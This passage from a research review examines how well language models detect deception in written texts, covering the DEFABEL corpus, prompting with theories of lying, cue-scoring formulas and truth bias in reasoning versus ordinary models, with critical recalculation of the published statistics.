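The two sets of opinions show similar results in most rows, as expected given their similar instructions. In the other texts, the cues are weaker, absent or reversed. For example, the authenticity score is one of the best signs of honesty in the opinions but a very weak sign of deception in the single sentences.

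Despite the null result for DEFABEL, deception may have a small effect on text length. Deceptive texts were slightly longer than truthful ones in all three corpora, with correlations of .05, .08 and .09. None of these is significant alone, but a correlation of about .07 across all 2,803 texts probably would be. Cognitive load theory predicts the opposite effect. The difference is also almost useless to a judge, who could reach only about 53% accuracy with it.

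The researchers then trained classifiers on these features, fine-tuned BERT-family models (RoBERTa for English and GottBERT for German), and prompted language models without giving them examples. The table shows balanced accuracy (%) on the held-out texts.

| Judge | DEFABEL, older German | DEFABEL, newer German | DEFABEL, English | DecOp | Cross-cultural | Plans | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
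| Logistic regression on features | 53 | 53 | 50 | 74 | 59 | 62 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned BERT model | 50 | 55 | 53 | 78 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 51 | 46 | 51 | 62 | 49 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 50 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 49 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 56 | 55 | 47 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 62 |

Every score on DEFABEL is close to 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 50% on the older German corpus because it called every text deceptive. In an earlier test by Velutharambath and colleagues, the best prompt for Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral, reached 51% accuracy on held-out texts, the same score as random guessing.

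The same methods work fairly well on some of the older datasets, which Velutharambath and colleagues attribute mainly to regularities from how the data were collected. The cues differ between datasets, and datasets with similar instructions have similar cues. The researchers' plots of the fine-tuned models' internal representations also fit this explanation, because each model generally separates deceptive from truthful texts best on the dataset it was trained on.

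Velutharambath and colleagues also cite the effect of examples in the prompt. On DecOp, GPT-4o mini scored 67% with four random examples and 76% with four that were similar in meaning to the text being judged. The researchers expect true signs of deception to lie in style rather than meaning, so they attribute the gain to reliance on other regularities in the text. But Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with random examples (80%) than with similar ones (74%), which makes this part of the argument less convincing.

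The study does not identify the regularities, but one may be the opinion itself. If most participants supported legal abortion, most arguments against it would be insincere, and a model that knew which opinions were common could guess the label. This is harder in DEFABEL because people were divided on its statements. The comparison also cannot rule out that people show more signs of deception when they argue against a moral conviction than when they argue against a factual belief, such as one about camels. In that case, some of the cues in the opinions would be real signs of deception that do not occur in DEFABEL.

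### From truth bias to lie bias and back

In the simple prompt, Velutharambath and colleagues told the models that an author could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. The models gave a label, then a short title for their reason and a longer explanation, so these explanations are post-hoc. In a more detailed prompt, the researchers listed things to consider, such as contradictions, vagueness and whether the emotions fit the situation, and explicitly told the models that an honest mistake is not a lie and that a true statement can be one.

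For the chain-of-thought prompt, the researchers changed the ending of the detailed prompt so that the model had to analyze the text for "deception cues" and write out its reasoning before giving a label. The table shows the share of English DEFABEL texts that each model judged truthful, with its balanced accuracy in parentheses. Half the texts are truthful.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with chain of thought |
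|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87% (51%) | 88% (48%) | 12% (48%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% (52%) | 83% (52%) | 44% (51%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% (47%) | 74% (47%) | 58% (49%) |
| GPT-4o | – | 89% (51%) | 87% (55%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 90% (52%) | 84% (50%) |

With the simple prompt, the three small models called nearly everything truthful. The chain-of-thought prompt made all three answer "deceptive" more often, and Mistral went from a strong truth bias to an equally strong lie bias. Its threshold *c* fell from about +1.2 to −1.2, while its d′ stayed at about −0.2, which is within the margin of error of zero. On the newer German corpus, the same change of prompt cut the share of texts Mistral called truthful from 89% to 3%, and its balanced accuracy was 50% with both prompts.

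The wording of the instruction may explain part of this shift. A model told to look for cues of deception will usually list some, and it then generates its label based on that list. The study can't separate this effect from that of reasoning itself, because none of the prompts called for step-by-step reasoning about signs of honesty.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B called most English texts truthful with or without a chain of thought. They were hardly more accurate than the small models. GPT-4o's 55% is the highest accuracy in the table, but guessing could produce that score on 150 texts. The larger models were therefore less prone to the change in threshold, but not clearly better at telling the texts apart.

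Reasoning before answering could make the models less accurate on DecOp, where the texts did contain cues they could use. With random examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 80% to 67% when it reasoned first. Its d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.0, so it became worse at telling deceptive texts from truthful ones, as well as changing its threshold for calling a text deceptive. With the detailed prompt and no examples, GPT-4o mini scored about 66% with or without reasoning, and Llama gained three points from reasoning. Reasoning first did not consistently help across models and datasets.

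One result on DEFABEL looks much better than the rest. Mistral 7B has an overall F1 score of 0.73 on the older German corpus, with a chain of thought and similar examples in its prompt. Mistral called every text deceptive. It therefore caught all of the deceptive ones (a recall of 1), and 57.4% of its accusations were right (a precision of 0.574), simply because that was the proportion of deceptive texts among those it answered:

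F1 (deceptive) = 2 × 0.574 × 1 / (0.574 + 1) = 0.73

Mistral recognized none of the truthful texts, so its F1 for them was 0. Its overall score should be the average of the F1 scores for truthful and deceptive texts, about 0.36, but the results table gives 0.73. Velutharambath and colleagues themselves call the score an artifact of labelling everything deceptive. The same error appears in GPT-4o mini's overall score of 0.71 on the plans, where it called every text truthful.

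### Four arguments about camels

Mistral 7B's judgments of four English texts about camels, made with the simple prompt, show what the reasons looked like. The texts cover every combination of a true or false claim with a sincere or insincere author.

| Claim | Did the author believe it? | Verdict | Main point of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humps store fat | Yes | Truthful | The information is accurate and corrects a misconception |
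| Humps store fat | No | Truthful | The information is correct and clears up misconceptions |
| Humps store water | Yes | Truthful | The explanation is accurate and debunks a misconception |
| Humps store water | No | Truthful | The author states a fact and corrects a misconception |

Mistral judged the two sincere authors correctly and the two insincere ones incorrectly, but it gave nearly the same reason for all four. It accepted both the claim that camel humps store fat and the claim that they store water, each time describing all or part of the opposite view as the misconception. Velutharambath and colleagues say the model tends to "parrot" what the authors claim.

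Every reason mentions accuracy, yet the model can't have compared all four claims with one consistent set of facts about camels. If it had, it would have objected to either the claims about fat or the claims about water. Perhaps it took each author's confident tone as evidence that the claim was accurate. Or, since the reasons are post-hoc, they may be unrelated to how it chose the label.

### Grouping the reasons for wrong verdicts

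To look for patterns on a larger scale, Velutharambath and colleagues collected the short reason titles from all the wrong verdicts Mistral gave with the simple prompt. A language model turned each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings had similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped the titles whose numbers were close. The researchers then read examples from each group, named the groups, and merged those that overlapped.

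When Mistral wrongly judged a sincere author to be deceptive, its stated reason was usually that the text was factually wrong. It made 115 such errors across the three DEFABEL corpora, and 98 of the reasons fell into groups about misinformation or the misrepresentation of facts or science. The prompt had told the model not to label people deceptive for sincerely believing something false. These errors are therefore the study's best evidence that the model treated factual accuracy as honesty.

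The results are less clear for the far more common error of calling a deceptive text truthful. The next table compares the reasons for this error in the English DEFABEL corpus and the dataset of personal plans.

| Group of reasons | DEFABEL, English (315 errors) | Plans (792 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding or misrepresentation | 22% | 1% |
| Truthful intent | 22% | under 1% |
| Honest tone, no deception | 17% | 72% |
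| Accurate claims, common beliefs or scientific facts | 14% | 1% |
| Personal belief and values | 8% | 1% |
| Consistency and coherence | 1% | 19% |
| Other | 17% | 6% |

Only 14% of the model's reasons on DEFABEL plainly appeal to accuracy or common knowledge. Velutharambath and colleagues also count "misunderstanding or misrepresentation" as a sign that the model was considering facts, but that category could equally include answers that called an author mistaken rather than dishonest, which is the distinction the model was prompted to make. Another 22% of the reasons mention the author's intent, which the model had been told to consider but had little evidence to judge.

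Mistral's reasons also changed with the subject. It wrote about facts when the texts contained facts, and about tone when they described someone's plans for next week, which nobody could check. It may have used different evidence for each kind of text, or it may just have written whatever justification fit.

The groups describe what Mistral wrote, and two things make it hard to infer from them what it based its verdicts on. First, the analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it can't show whether Mistral cited facts less often when it was right. In the camel examples, at least, it cited them just as much. Second, a model that calls nearly every text truthful will miss most of the deceptive ones whatever it bases its verdicts on, so the many missed deceptions aren't specific evidence that Mistral judged by factual accuracy.

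A better test would compare the verdicts on true and false claims. If Mistral treats factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, it should call arguments for false claims deceptive more often than arguments for true ones, whether or not the writers believed the claims. The labels in DEFABEL make this comparison possible, but the study does not report it. An experimenter could also swap "fat" and "water" in one of the camel texts and see whether the verdict changes.

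Velutharambath and colleagues did make such a comparison for a different task in their work on the older German corpus. They asked two models whether each argument supported its statement. The right answer was always yes, since every writer had argued in favor, and the truth of the statement should have made no difference. A small model called mDeBERTa recognized the support in 81% of the arguments for true statements and 70% of those for false ones, so the truth of the statement did affect its answers. An earlier version of Mistral 7B recognized 76% of both. Mistral's result is a reason not to assume that factual accuracy influences everything the model does, though it doesn't directly measure the model's verdicts on honesty.

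### Whether the texts contain anything to detect

If sincere and insincere arguments read alike, no judge could tell them apart, and a score of 50% would not measure the models' skill. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that people trying to persuade use the same techniques whether or not they believe their case. The participants also had little to lose, and writing a deceptive argument at a researcher's request probably feels different from hiding homework from one's parents.

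For that reason, the results do not show that written deception is undetectable in general, and Velutharambath and colleagues limit their conclusion to low-stakes settings. Even within DEFABEL, the evidence does not establish that the texts contain no signal of deception. The classifiers learned from at most 828 texts, and the study has no human readers for comparison. Velutharambath and colleagues also report that the participants who wrote the older German texts rated their own sincere arguments as more convincing than their insincere ones (3.34 against 2.91 out of 5) and were more familiar with the topics of the sincere ones (2.27 against 1.93 out of 4).

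GPT-4o mini's verdicts also weakly distinguished insincere from sincere texts in German. On the newer German corpus, with the simple prompt, it labelled about 15% of the insincere texts deceptive and 7% of the sincere ones. With 484 texts of each kind, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the older German corpus, the figures were 27% and 12%. Both corpora give a d′ of about 0.5, twice the average for people, although a strong truth bias kept the model's accuracy low. In English the difference disappeared, with 11% of the insincere texts labelled deceptive and 14% of the sincere ones.

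The model may have reached this result without noticing anything in the writing. Few people would probably name "broccoli adds decades to your life" as their strongest belief, so most arguments for it are probably insincere, and a judge could flag them just because the claim is implausible. But the English corpus uses the same claims, so this does not explain the difference between the languages.

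The prompts required the models to judge each text's author as lying or not lying, with no option to answer that nobody could tell. That may have been the best answer for many of these texts, but the models gave a verdict and a reason every time.

All of the prompted models date from 2024, and there seem to be no published results for newer ones on DEFABEL. A model from late 2026 would know far more about topics such as camels and watermelon seeds, but that alone would not help much, because a judge with perfect knowledge of the facts would reach only 54% on the older German corpus. If a newer model scored well above 54% on unseen topics, and did equally well on plausible and implausible claims, that would be good evidence that insincere arguments read differently from sincere ones.

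## Seven theories of lying given to four models as instructions

In the DEFABEL experiments, longer prompts that listed possible signs of deception mostly changed how readily the models called a text deceptive. Markowitz and Levine tried better-developed advice, giving four models seven theories from deception research as instructions. For half of the verdicts, they also included passages from the theorists' publications.

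### The texts, the theories and the retrieved passages

The 700 texts included 200 hotel reviews, 200 descriptions of acquaintances and 121 trial clips from the collections that Miah and colleagues used. The others were interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Of these transcripts, 112 have only one side of the conversation and 67 have both. GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every text under each theory, with and without the added passages, for a total of 39,200 verdicts. The last two models are much newer than most of the judges discussed so far, though none of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026.

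Three of the theories suit written text. The verifiability approach relies on checkable details, the "details and complications" theory predicts that honest accounts have more of both, and information manipulation theory holds that deceivers mostly leave things out. Ekman's leakage approach and the four-factor theory rely largely on emotion and behavior, which a transcript hardly records. Interpersonal deception theory concerns the back-and-forth between two speakers. Truth-default theory holds that people presume honesty and that most messages are honest. Levine developed truth-default theory but did not help build the system or calculate the results.

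Markowitz and Levine added the passages by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the prompt. They asked the theorists for their most important works, chose the works themselves where a theorist declined or could not be reached, and split the resulting 50 sources into 5,808 passages. The program used each text as the query for two searches, one for shared keywords and one for similar meaning, then merged the two rankings and gave the model the top six passages. Searching with a hotel review may therefore have returned passages on a similar subject, whether or not they helped the model judge the review.

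The baseline prompt lacked the six passages and the request to cite them, but it still summarized the theory's core principles. Because both conditions included the theory in some form, comparing them can show what the passages added to the summary but not what the theory itself added.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and threshold

Accuracy was almost the same with the passages (54.5%) as without them (54.6%). The passages slightly lowered the share of texts judged truthful, from 59.7% to 57.0%. The choice of theory mattered far more. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies on truthful and deceptive texts, combining the results with and without the passages.

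| Theory | Accuracy | Judged truthful | Truthful texts right | Deceptive texts right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 0.51 | −0.53 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
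| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | −0.04 | 0.23 |

Accuracy varied by eight percentage points, while the share of texts judged truthful varied by 56 percentage points. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a decision rule for choosing an answer when they had little evidence, but no additional diagnostic information about the text.

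Raw accuracy is a poor test of this conclusion. Of the 700 texts, 416 were truthful, so a judge that always answered "truthful" would score 59.4%, higher than any theory in the table. Truth-default theory has the second-highest accuracy, despite a d′ of only 0.07, because it brought the models close to always answering "truthful".

The d′ figures do not contradict the conclusion either, although they seem to when all five sets of texts are pooled. Two theories about verbal detail, "details and complications" and the verifiability approach, then both reach about 0.5, twice the average for people, while the other five theories are near zero. But the sets are very different, and this advantage disappears when each is taken separately. This table gives d′ for the four larger sets, again with both conditions combined.

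| Theory | Hotel reviews | Trial clips | Acquaintances | Cheating interviews (one side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Truth-default theory | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Verifiability approach | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Four-factor theory | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Information manipulation theory | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
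| Interpersonal deception theory | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The models' sensitivity (d′) depended on the texts and hardly at all on the theory. On the hotel reviews, accuracy ranged from 52% under truth-default theory to 69% under the verifiability approach, but d′ was about 1 under both. The threshold (c) varied much more, from about −0.1 under details and complications to 2.1 under truth-default theory. With a neutral threshold, the models would have scored about 67% on these reviews under truth-default theory.

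The pooled figures are misleading because the theories changed how readily the models called a text truthful, and the change varied with the type of text. Under Ekman's approach, the models called 83% of the hotel reviews truthful, though half were invented, but only 28% of the cheating interviews, though 84% were honest. When the two sets are pooled, the models therefore seem to call deceptive texts truthful more often than honest ones. Under the details and complications approach, they called just under half of each set truthful, which distorted the pooled score less.

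So Markowitz and Levine's interpretation holds, with one amendment. The rule that a model took from a theory was more than a general tendency to judge text deceptive, since the same theory could make the model lean towards judging reviews truthful and students under questioning deceptive.

Pooling the four models can also lower the measured d′ if their thresholds differ, and the second table does not correct for this. For example, if two judges each have a d′ of 1 but thresholds of +1 and −1, their combined verdicts give a d′ of only about 0.6. The individual models' sensitivity may therefore be higher than these figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on average, but it also called the most texts truthful, which alone can raise accuracy on a mostly truthful set.

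The published margin of error, about 1.3 points on each theory's accuracy, is also too narrow because it treats all 5,600 verdicts per theory as independent. Those verdicts cover the same 700 texts, each judged eight times. If the eight verdicts on a text always agreed, the margin would be 3.7 points.

### The cheating interviews

Accuracy on the one-sided interviews ranged from 28.8%, under interpersonal deception theory with passages, to 73.9%, under truth-default theory with passages. A reader could easily take this for a large difference in skill. But 94 of the 112 students were honest, and a judge without any skill would have produced nearly the same spread. The accuracy to expect from a judge that ignores the text is:

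(share judged truthful × share actually truthful) + (share judged deceptive × share actually deceptive)

When given interpersonal deception theory as instructions, the models judged 22.1% of the interviews truthful, which gives an expected accuracy of 31%. When given truth-default theory, they judged 85.5% truthful, which gives an expected accuracy of 74%.

Markowitz and Levine suggest that a theory may work better on texts that suit it. They note that interpersonal deception theory did better on the two-sided interviews (about 43%) than on the one-sided ones (about 31%). By the same calculation, most of this gain arose because the models called more of the two-sided interviews truthful and 62 of those 67 students were honest. The verifiability approach, which has no special connection with dialogue, gained more than 20 points. Only five students in the two-sided set had lied, too few to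 show whether any theory helped to catch liars.

### What the citations and rationales can show

The models had to explain every verdict, and those that received passages also had to cite the ones that had informed it. Because the output format required a citation, a model had to name a passage even if it would have given the same verdict without any, so a citation doesn't show that the passage affected the verdict. Removing the passages left accuracy unchanged and moved the average share of truthful verdicts by less than three points. Individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in these averages, so the results don't prove that the cited passages had no effect. A direct test would remove only the cited passage and run the model again, then do the same with a passage it had not cited.

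There is better evidence that the theory itself influenced the verdicts, because the models judged the same texts under every theory and their verdicts changed dramatically. A rationale that mentions verifiable details under the verifiability approach may therefore be partly faithful. It would still be wrong about the text if the instruction had only made the model suspicious of everything. An experimenter could test whether checkable details affect the verdict by adding a named witness or a receipt to the text.

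Markowitz and Levine also used LIWC, the word-counting program, to compare the style of the rationales. Rationales written under interpersonal deception, information manipulation and truth-default theory were the most formal. Those written under the verifiability approach and details and complications were more like narratives and had the most words such as "because", "understand" and "know". Psychologists sometimes treat such words as a sign that a person is working through a problem. Markowitz and Levine tentatively suggest that this kind of effort may be linked to accuracy.

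The link is weak even as a correlation. Truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy but some of the lowest counts of these words. The apparent advantage of the two detail-based theories comes largely from pooling. The theories also call for different vocabulary, so a model told to consider whether anyone could know or confirm a claim will probably write "know" more often, regardless of how much computation goes into its answer.

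### Advice that lowers the threshold

Qu and colleagues got better results with advice based on data. They took 30 words that a word-frequency classifier had found useful on the Chicago hotel reviews and asked models what writing habits might explain them. The answers yielded nine descriptions. For example, genuine reviews mention prices, booking sites and landmarks, while invented ones overemphasize luxury and tell staged stories about husbands and vacations. All four models judged the reviews more accurately with these descriptions in the prompt. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the published precision and recall.

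| Model | Accuracy without and with advice | d′ without and with | c without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% → 67.8% | 1.21 → 1.19 | 0.96 → 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% → 69.6% | 1.01 → 1.08 | 0.55 → 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% → 66.0% | 1.02 → 1.07 | 0.86 → 0.73 |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% → 59.6% | 0.47 → 0.77 | 1.10 → 0.96 |

Qu and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the descriptions capture real patterns. That is plausible for Nova Pro, but the other three models gained mostly because the advice made them more likely to answer "deceptive", which corrected some of their truth bias. The descriptions also came from the same 1,600 reviews that the models then judged, so the descriptions were not tested on held-out reviews.

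### Scoring the cues and computing the verdict

Advice leaves a model free to use it, ignore it or cite it afterwards for a verdict reached in some other way. An evaluator can remove much of this freedom by splitting the task. The model scores a few named cues, such as the amount of detail on a scale from 0 to 10, and does not give a verdict. A formula, fixed in advance, then computes one:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

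Here each *s* is the score for a cue and each *w* is that cue's weight, and the verdict is "deceptive" if the total exceeds a set limit. Because the verdict is calculated from the scores and weights, a user who disputes one score can check whether correcting it would change the verdict.

Much of the evidence that such a rule could work comes from studies of people. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which participants judged true and false accounts of recent activities. In two of the studies, with 338 participants in total, people who rated truthfulness directly gave honest and deceptive statements almost the same ratings (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). People who rated only how detailed the statements were rated the honest ones as much more detailed (a difference of 1.11 standard deviations).

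In another study, 44 students either carried out a mock theft of an exam or looked for a place to study. Interviewers then rated the detail in each student's account from 0 to 10 and counted a score of six or more as truthful. This rule correctly classified 21 of the 23 honest students and 14 of the 21 liars, or 79% overall, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

The choice of cue matters as much as the simplicity of the rule. When participants watched 12 of these interviews and rated how much the speaker looked away, their ratings hardly distinguished liars from truth-tellers, so a rule based on gaze would be transparent but would barely help to tell them apart.

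In the last study, participants who rated only detail and received the six-point rule were right 66.4% of the time. Others, who rated detail and three further cues but had no formula for combining the four ratings, were right 59.1% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show whether the single cue or the explicit rule helped. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) separates the two in a replication with 549 participants. Accuracy was 67% with one cue and the rule, 62.4% with one cue and no rule, and 64.2% with four cues and no rule. Using a single cue brought no benefit without the rule. Even with the rule, its lead over four cues was less than three percentage points, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

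Telling people to look for detail without giving them a threshold can make them worse at detecting deception. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers recognized a deceptive interviewee 43% of the time without special instructions and only 23% of the time when told to pay attention to detail. The instruction also made them find the interviewee more believable. The theories had a similar effect on the language models, where advice about a cue moved the threshold.

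*Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues* explains that researchers still disagree about whether expert judges fail because they misjudge the cues or because they struggle to combine them. The two steps also help with this question. A fixed formula combines the scores correctly every time, so any remaining errors must come from the scores, the choice of cues or the weights.

### Two attempts with language models

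Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, had GPT-4 label cues to deception before deciding who was telling the truth. They used 150 sessions of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and four judges questioned them to find the real one. The real contestant had to answer truthfully, while the two impostors could lie. For each exchange, GPT-4 labelled whether the answer contradicted a sworn statement about the real person, and whether it was ambiguous, overconfident or a half-truth. A second call to GPT-4 then read the labelled conversation and chose a contestant.

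This method picked the right contestant in 39.3% of the sessions, compared with 33.3% for guessing, 32.0% for an ordinary chain of thought and 41.3% for the show's judges, who could also see and hear the contestants. Over 150 sessions, guessing would reach at least 39.3% about one time in fourteen, and 39.3% is the best result from several combinations of models. Leaving out any one of the four cues lowered accuracy to between 32% and 35%, a drop of only about six to eleven sessions.

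Hazra and Majumder call the design a bottleneck because the decision is meant to rest on the information in the cue labels. But in the second call the model had the conversation as well as the labels, and no fixed formula tied its choice to the labels. It could therefore have chosen a contestant for other reasons and cited the labels afterwards. When Hazra and Majumder trained a conventional classifier on numerical representations of the cue labels alone, it scored 35.3%, close to guessing.

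Human raters preferred the bottleneck method's explanations to those from GPT-4's chain of thought in 97% of comparisons. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful to how the method reached its verdicts.

Qu and colleagues came closer to a fixed formula. They had Gemma 7B score every hotel review on each of the nine descriptions, then trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of this kind, on the Chicago reviews. This classifier did better on reviews from New York, Houston and Los Angeles than one trained on word frequencies. The descriptions had mostly shifted the threshold when given as advice, but they were useful as inputs to a formula, even for hotels that weren't used in writing them. Paid workers also wrote the invented reviews for these three cities, though, so the formula may still reflect the assignment they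 were given.

### Errors that remain in the scores

A fixed formula guarantees that the scores produced the verdict, but not that each score measures what its name suggests. Qu and colleagues prompted Gemma to write a review that emphasized luxury, rather than asking it to rate how strongly a review did so. They then calculated how probable the actual review would be under that prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A long review gets a low probability under all nine descriptions because there are more probabilities to multiply. Unless the calculation corrects for length, the luxury score used in the regression could reflect length or ordinary wording instead.

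Even a simple count can go wrong in this way. *Honesty repeats itself* compared human coders with two programs, LIWC and Text Inspector, on the total amount of detail in statements from eight datasets. LIWC found the largest difference between honest and false accounts. A second experiment traced this advantage to repetition. Honest accounts repeated more words, mostly function words such as "the" and "of", and LIWC counted the repeats. If a formula used LIWC's score, a high "detail" score would be the correct explanation for a verdict of "truthful", but the statement might only have been repetitive. *Honesty repeats itself* also found that automated coding was not necessarily better than human coding at classifying the accounts.

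Detail can count for or against a speaker, as it did in a game show session about a driving champion. GPT-4 took one contestant's detailed answers as a possible sign of an impostor, whereas the rule of Verschuere and colleagues would have counted them in his favor. GPT-4 chose another contestant as the champion, one who did not know what double clutching was. All four human judges identified the real champion, whose Southern accent matched the sworn statement. A formula can't make up for a cue missing from its list, and the transcript did not record accents.

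Thresholds may not work in new settings either. The six-point rule worked on students who had been encouraged to talk for ten minutes about the past half hour. Most 80-word trial clips would probably score below six, whoever was speaking, so the rule would classify almost every witness as deceptive. Researchers would have to reset the threshold using labelled clips and test it on others.

Even with good scores, a formula can only be as accurate as the cues allow. Loconte and colleagues cite estimates of about 55% accuracy for single cues counted by software and 60% for verifiable details. Combining many cues could in theory reach about 68%. Trained coders using criteria-based content analysis or reality monitoring reach about 70%, although researchers have often measured this on the same small samples they used to develop the scoring.

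Loconte and colleagues nevertheless see coding cues as a more immediate use for these programs than giving verdicts, partly because people can inspect the result. Automated coding would also address a practical objection in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, that investigators seldom have time to transcribe an interview and count its details by hand.

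A language model that scores cues can still let an unstated verdict influence the scores. If a statement seems suspicious for some other reason, the model may give it a 4 for detail instead of a 7, and the formula will then produce a result that looks objective but reflects that suspicion. Leaving the purpose of the scoring out of the prompt might reduce the risk, although hiding the purpose made little difference with people in one of the studies by Verschuere and colleagues. Detail ratings separated honest from deceptive statements by 0.97 standard deviations when participants knew they were looking for lies, and by 1.02 when they did not.

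## Reasoning models and ordinary models judging the same hotel reviews

The first chatbots that researchers tested as judges of honesty called texts truthful more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 verdicts from people and chatbots on hotel reviews and other texts. People called between 59% and 64% of the texts truthful, depending on the prompt, while the chatbots called between 67% and 99% truthful. GPT-4's answers also showed no suspicion of deception when the prompt didn't ask about honesty, much as truth-default theory predicts for people.

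The range for the chatbots is so wide because the prompts differed. When the prompt only asked whether the writer was lying, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and a GPT-4 chatbot called ChatSonic together caught 1% of the deceptive texts. When the prompt added that half of the texts were deceptive, they caught 45%, but their accuracy on truthful texts fell from almost 100% to 78%. These rates imply that the threshold c fell from about 2.6 to 0.5, and that d′ was about 0.5 with the first prompt and 0.6 with the second. The first d′ is unreliable because it comes from rates so close to 0% and 100%. Still, the chatbots may have been somewhat able to tell the texts apart even when an extreme threshold kept this from showing in their accuracy scores.

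### Eight models and three prompts

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested whether newer reasoning models have the same bias. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. The paper paired three of them with ordinary models from the same companies: OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. It also tested o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight are well behind the best models of late 2026.

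Each model judged 200 of the Chicago hotel reviews, 100 genuine and 100 invented, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each group. The first prompt was neutral and asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second said that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and the third said that half of the texts were deceptive. The models gave 4,800 verdicts in total. Each cell in the table gives three figures, one for each prompt in this order, and d′ is calculated from the published accuracies on genuine and invented reviews.

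| Model | Type | Judged truthful (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 57.5 / 49.5 / 56.5 | 0.90 / 1.32 / 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 66.5 / 29.0 / 39.0 | 1.16 / 0.56 / 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 92.5 / 69.0 / 74.5 | 0.36 / 0.64 / 0.41 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 94.0 / 95.0 / 76.5 | 0.27 / 0.65 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 94.5 / 93.0 / 85.0 | 1.04 / 0.88 / 1.27 |
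| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary | 79.5 / 65.5 / 55.5 | 0.97 / 0.47 / 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary | 60.0 / 53.5 / 52.5 | 0.21 / 0.03 / 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary | 53.0 / 51.5 / 21.5 | 0.25 / 0.08 / 0.03 |

On average, the reasoning models in the three pairs called 59.3% of the reviews truthful and the ordinary models 71.0%. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less truth bias than ordinary ones but more than people. The comparison with people is doubtful, since 59.3% is at the bottom of the range Markowitz and Hancock found for people.

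Whether the reasoning models were less truth-biased than the ordinary ones depends on which models are counted. R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful under the neutral prompt, compared with 60% for V3, and it was also the more truth-biased of the two under the other prompts. The overall difference of 12 points is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because this pair, one of only three, differs by 23 points on average in the opposite direction. The averages also leave out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When all eight models are counted, the order reverses, with the reasoning models calling 66.6% of the reviews truthful and the ordinary models 63.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's age may justify leaving it out, but the same reason doesn't apply to o4-mini, which was released together with o3.

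GPT-3.5 Turbo also complicates the comparison with the earlier chatbots. Barkett and colleagues included it because the GPT-3.5 that Markowitz and Hancock had used was no longer available. It called about half of the reviews truthful under the first two prompts, compared with 97% to 99% for the earlier chatbots, and only 21.5% when the prompt said that half were deceptive. Its d′ was close to zero throughout, meaning it could barely tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. It was the oldest model in the test and had the lowest share of truthful verdicts, so a low share is not in itself a sign of progress.

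### Two models with similar skill and different thresholds

Barkett and colleagues present o3 as the best reasoning model and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the best ordinary one. Under the neutral prompt, o3 was right about 67% of the reviews and Haiku about 62.5%, which looks like a modest advantage in skill. But o3 recognized 59 of the 100 invented reviews and wrongly accused the authors of 25 genuine ones, while Haiku recognized 33 and wrongly accused 8. Using the formulas for sensitivity and threshold:

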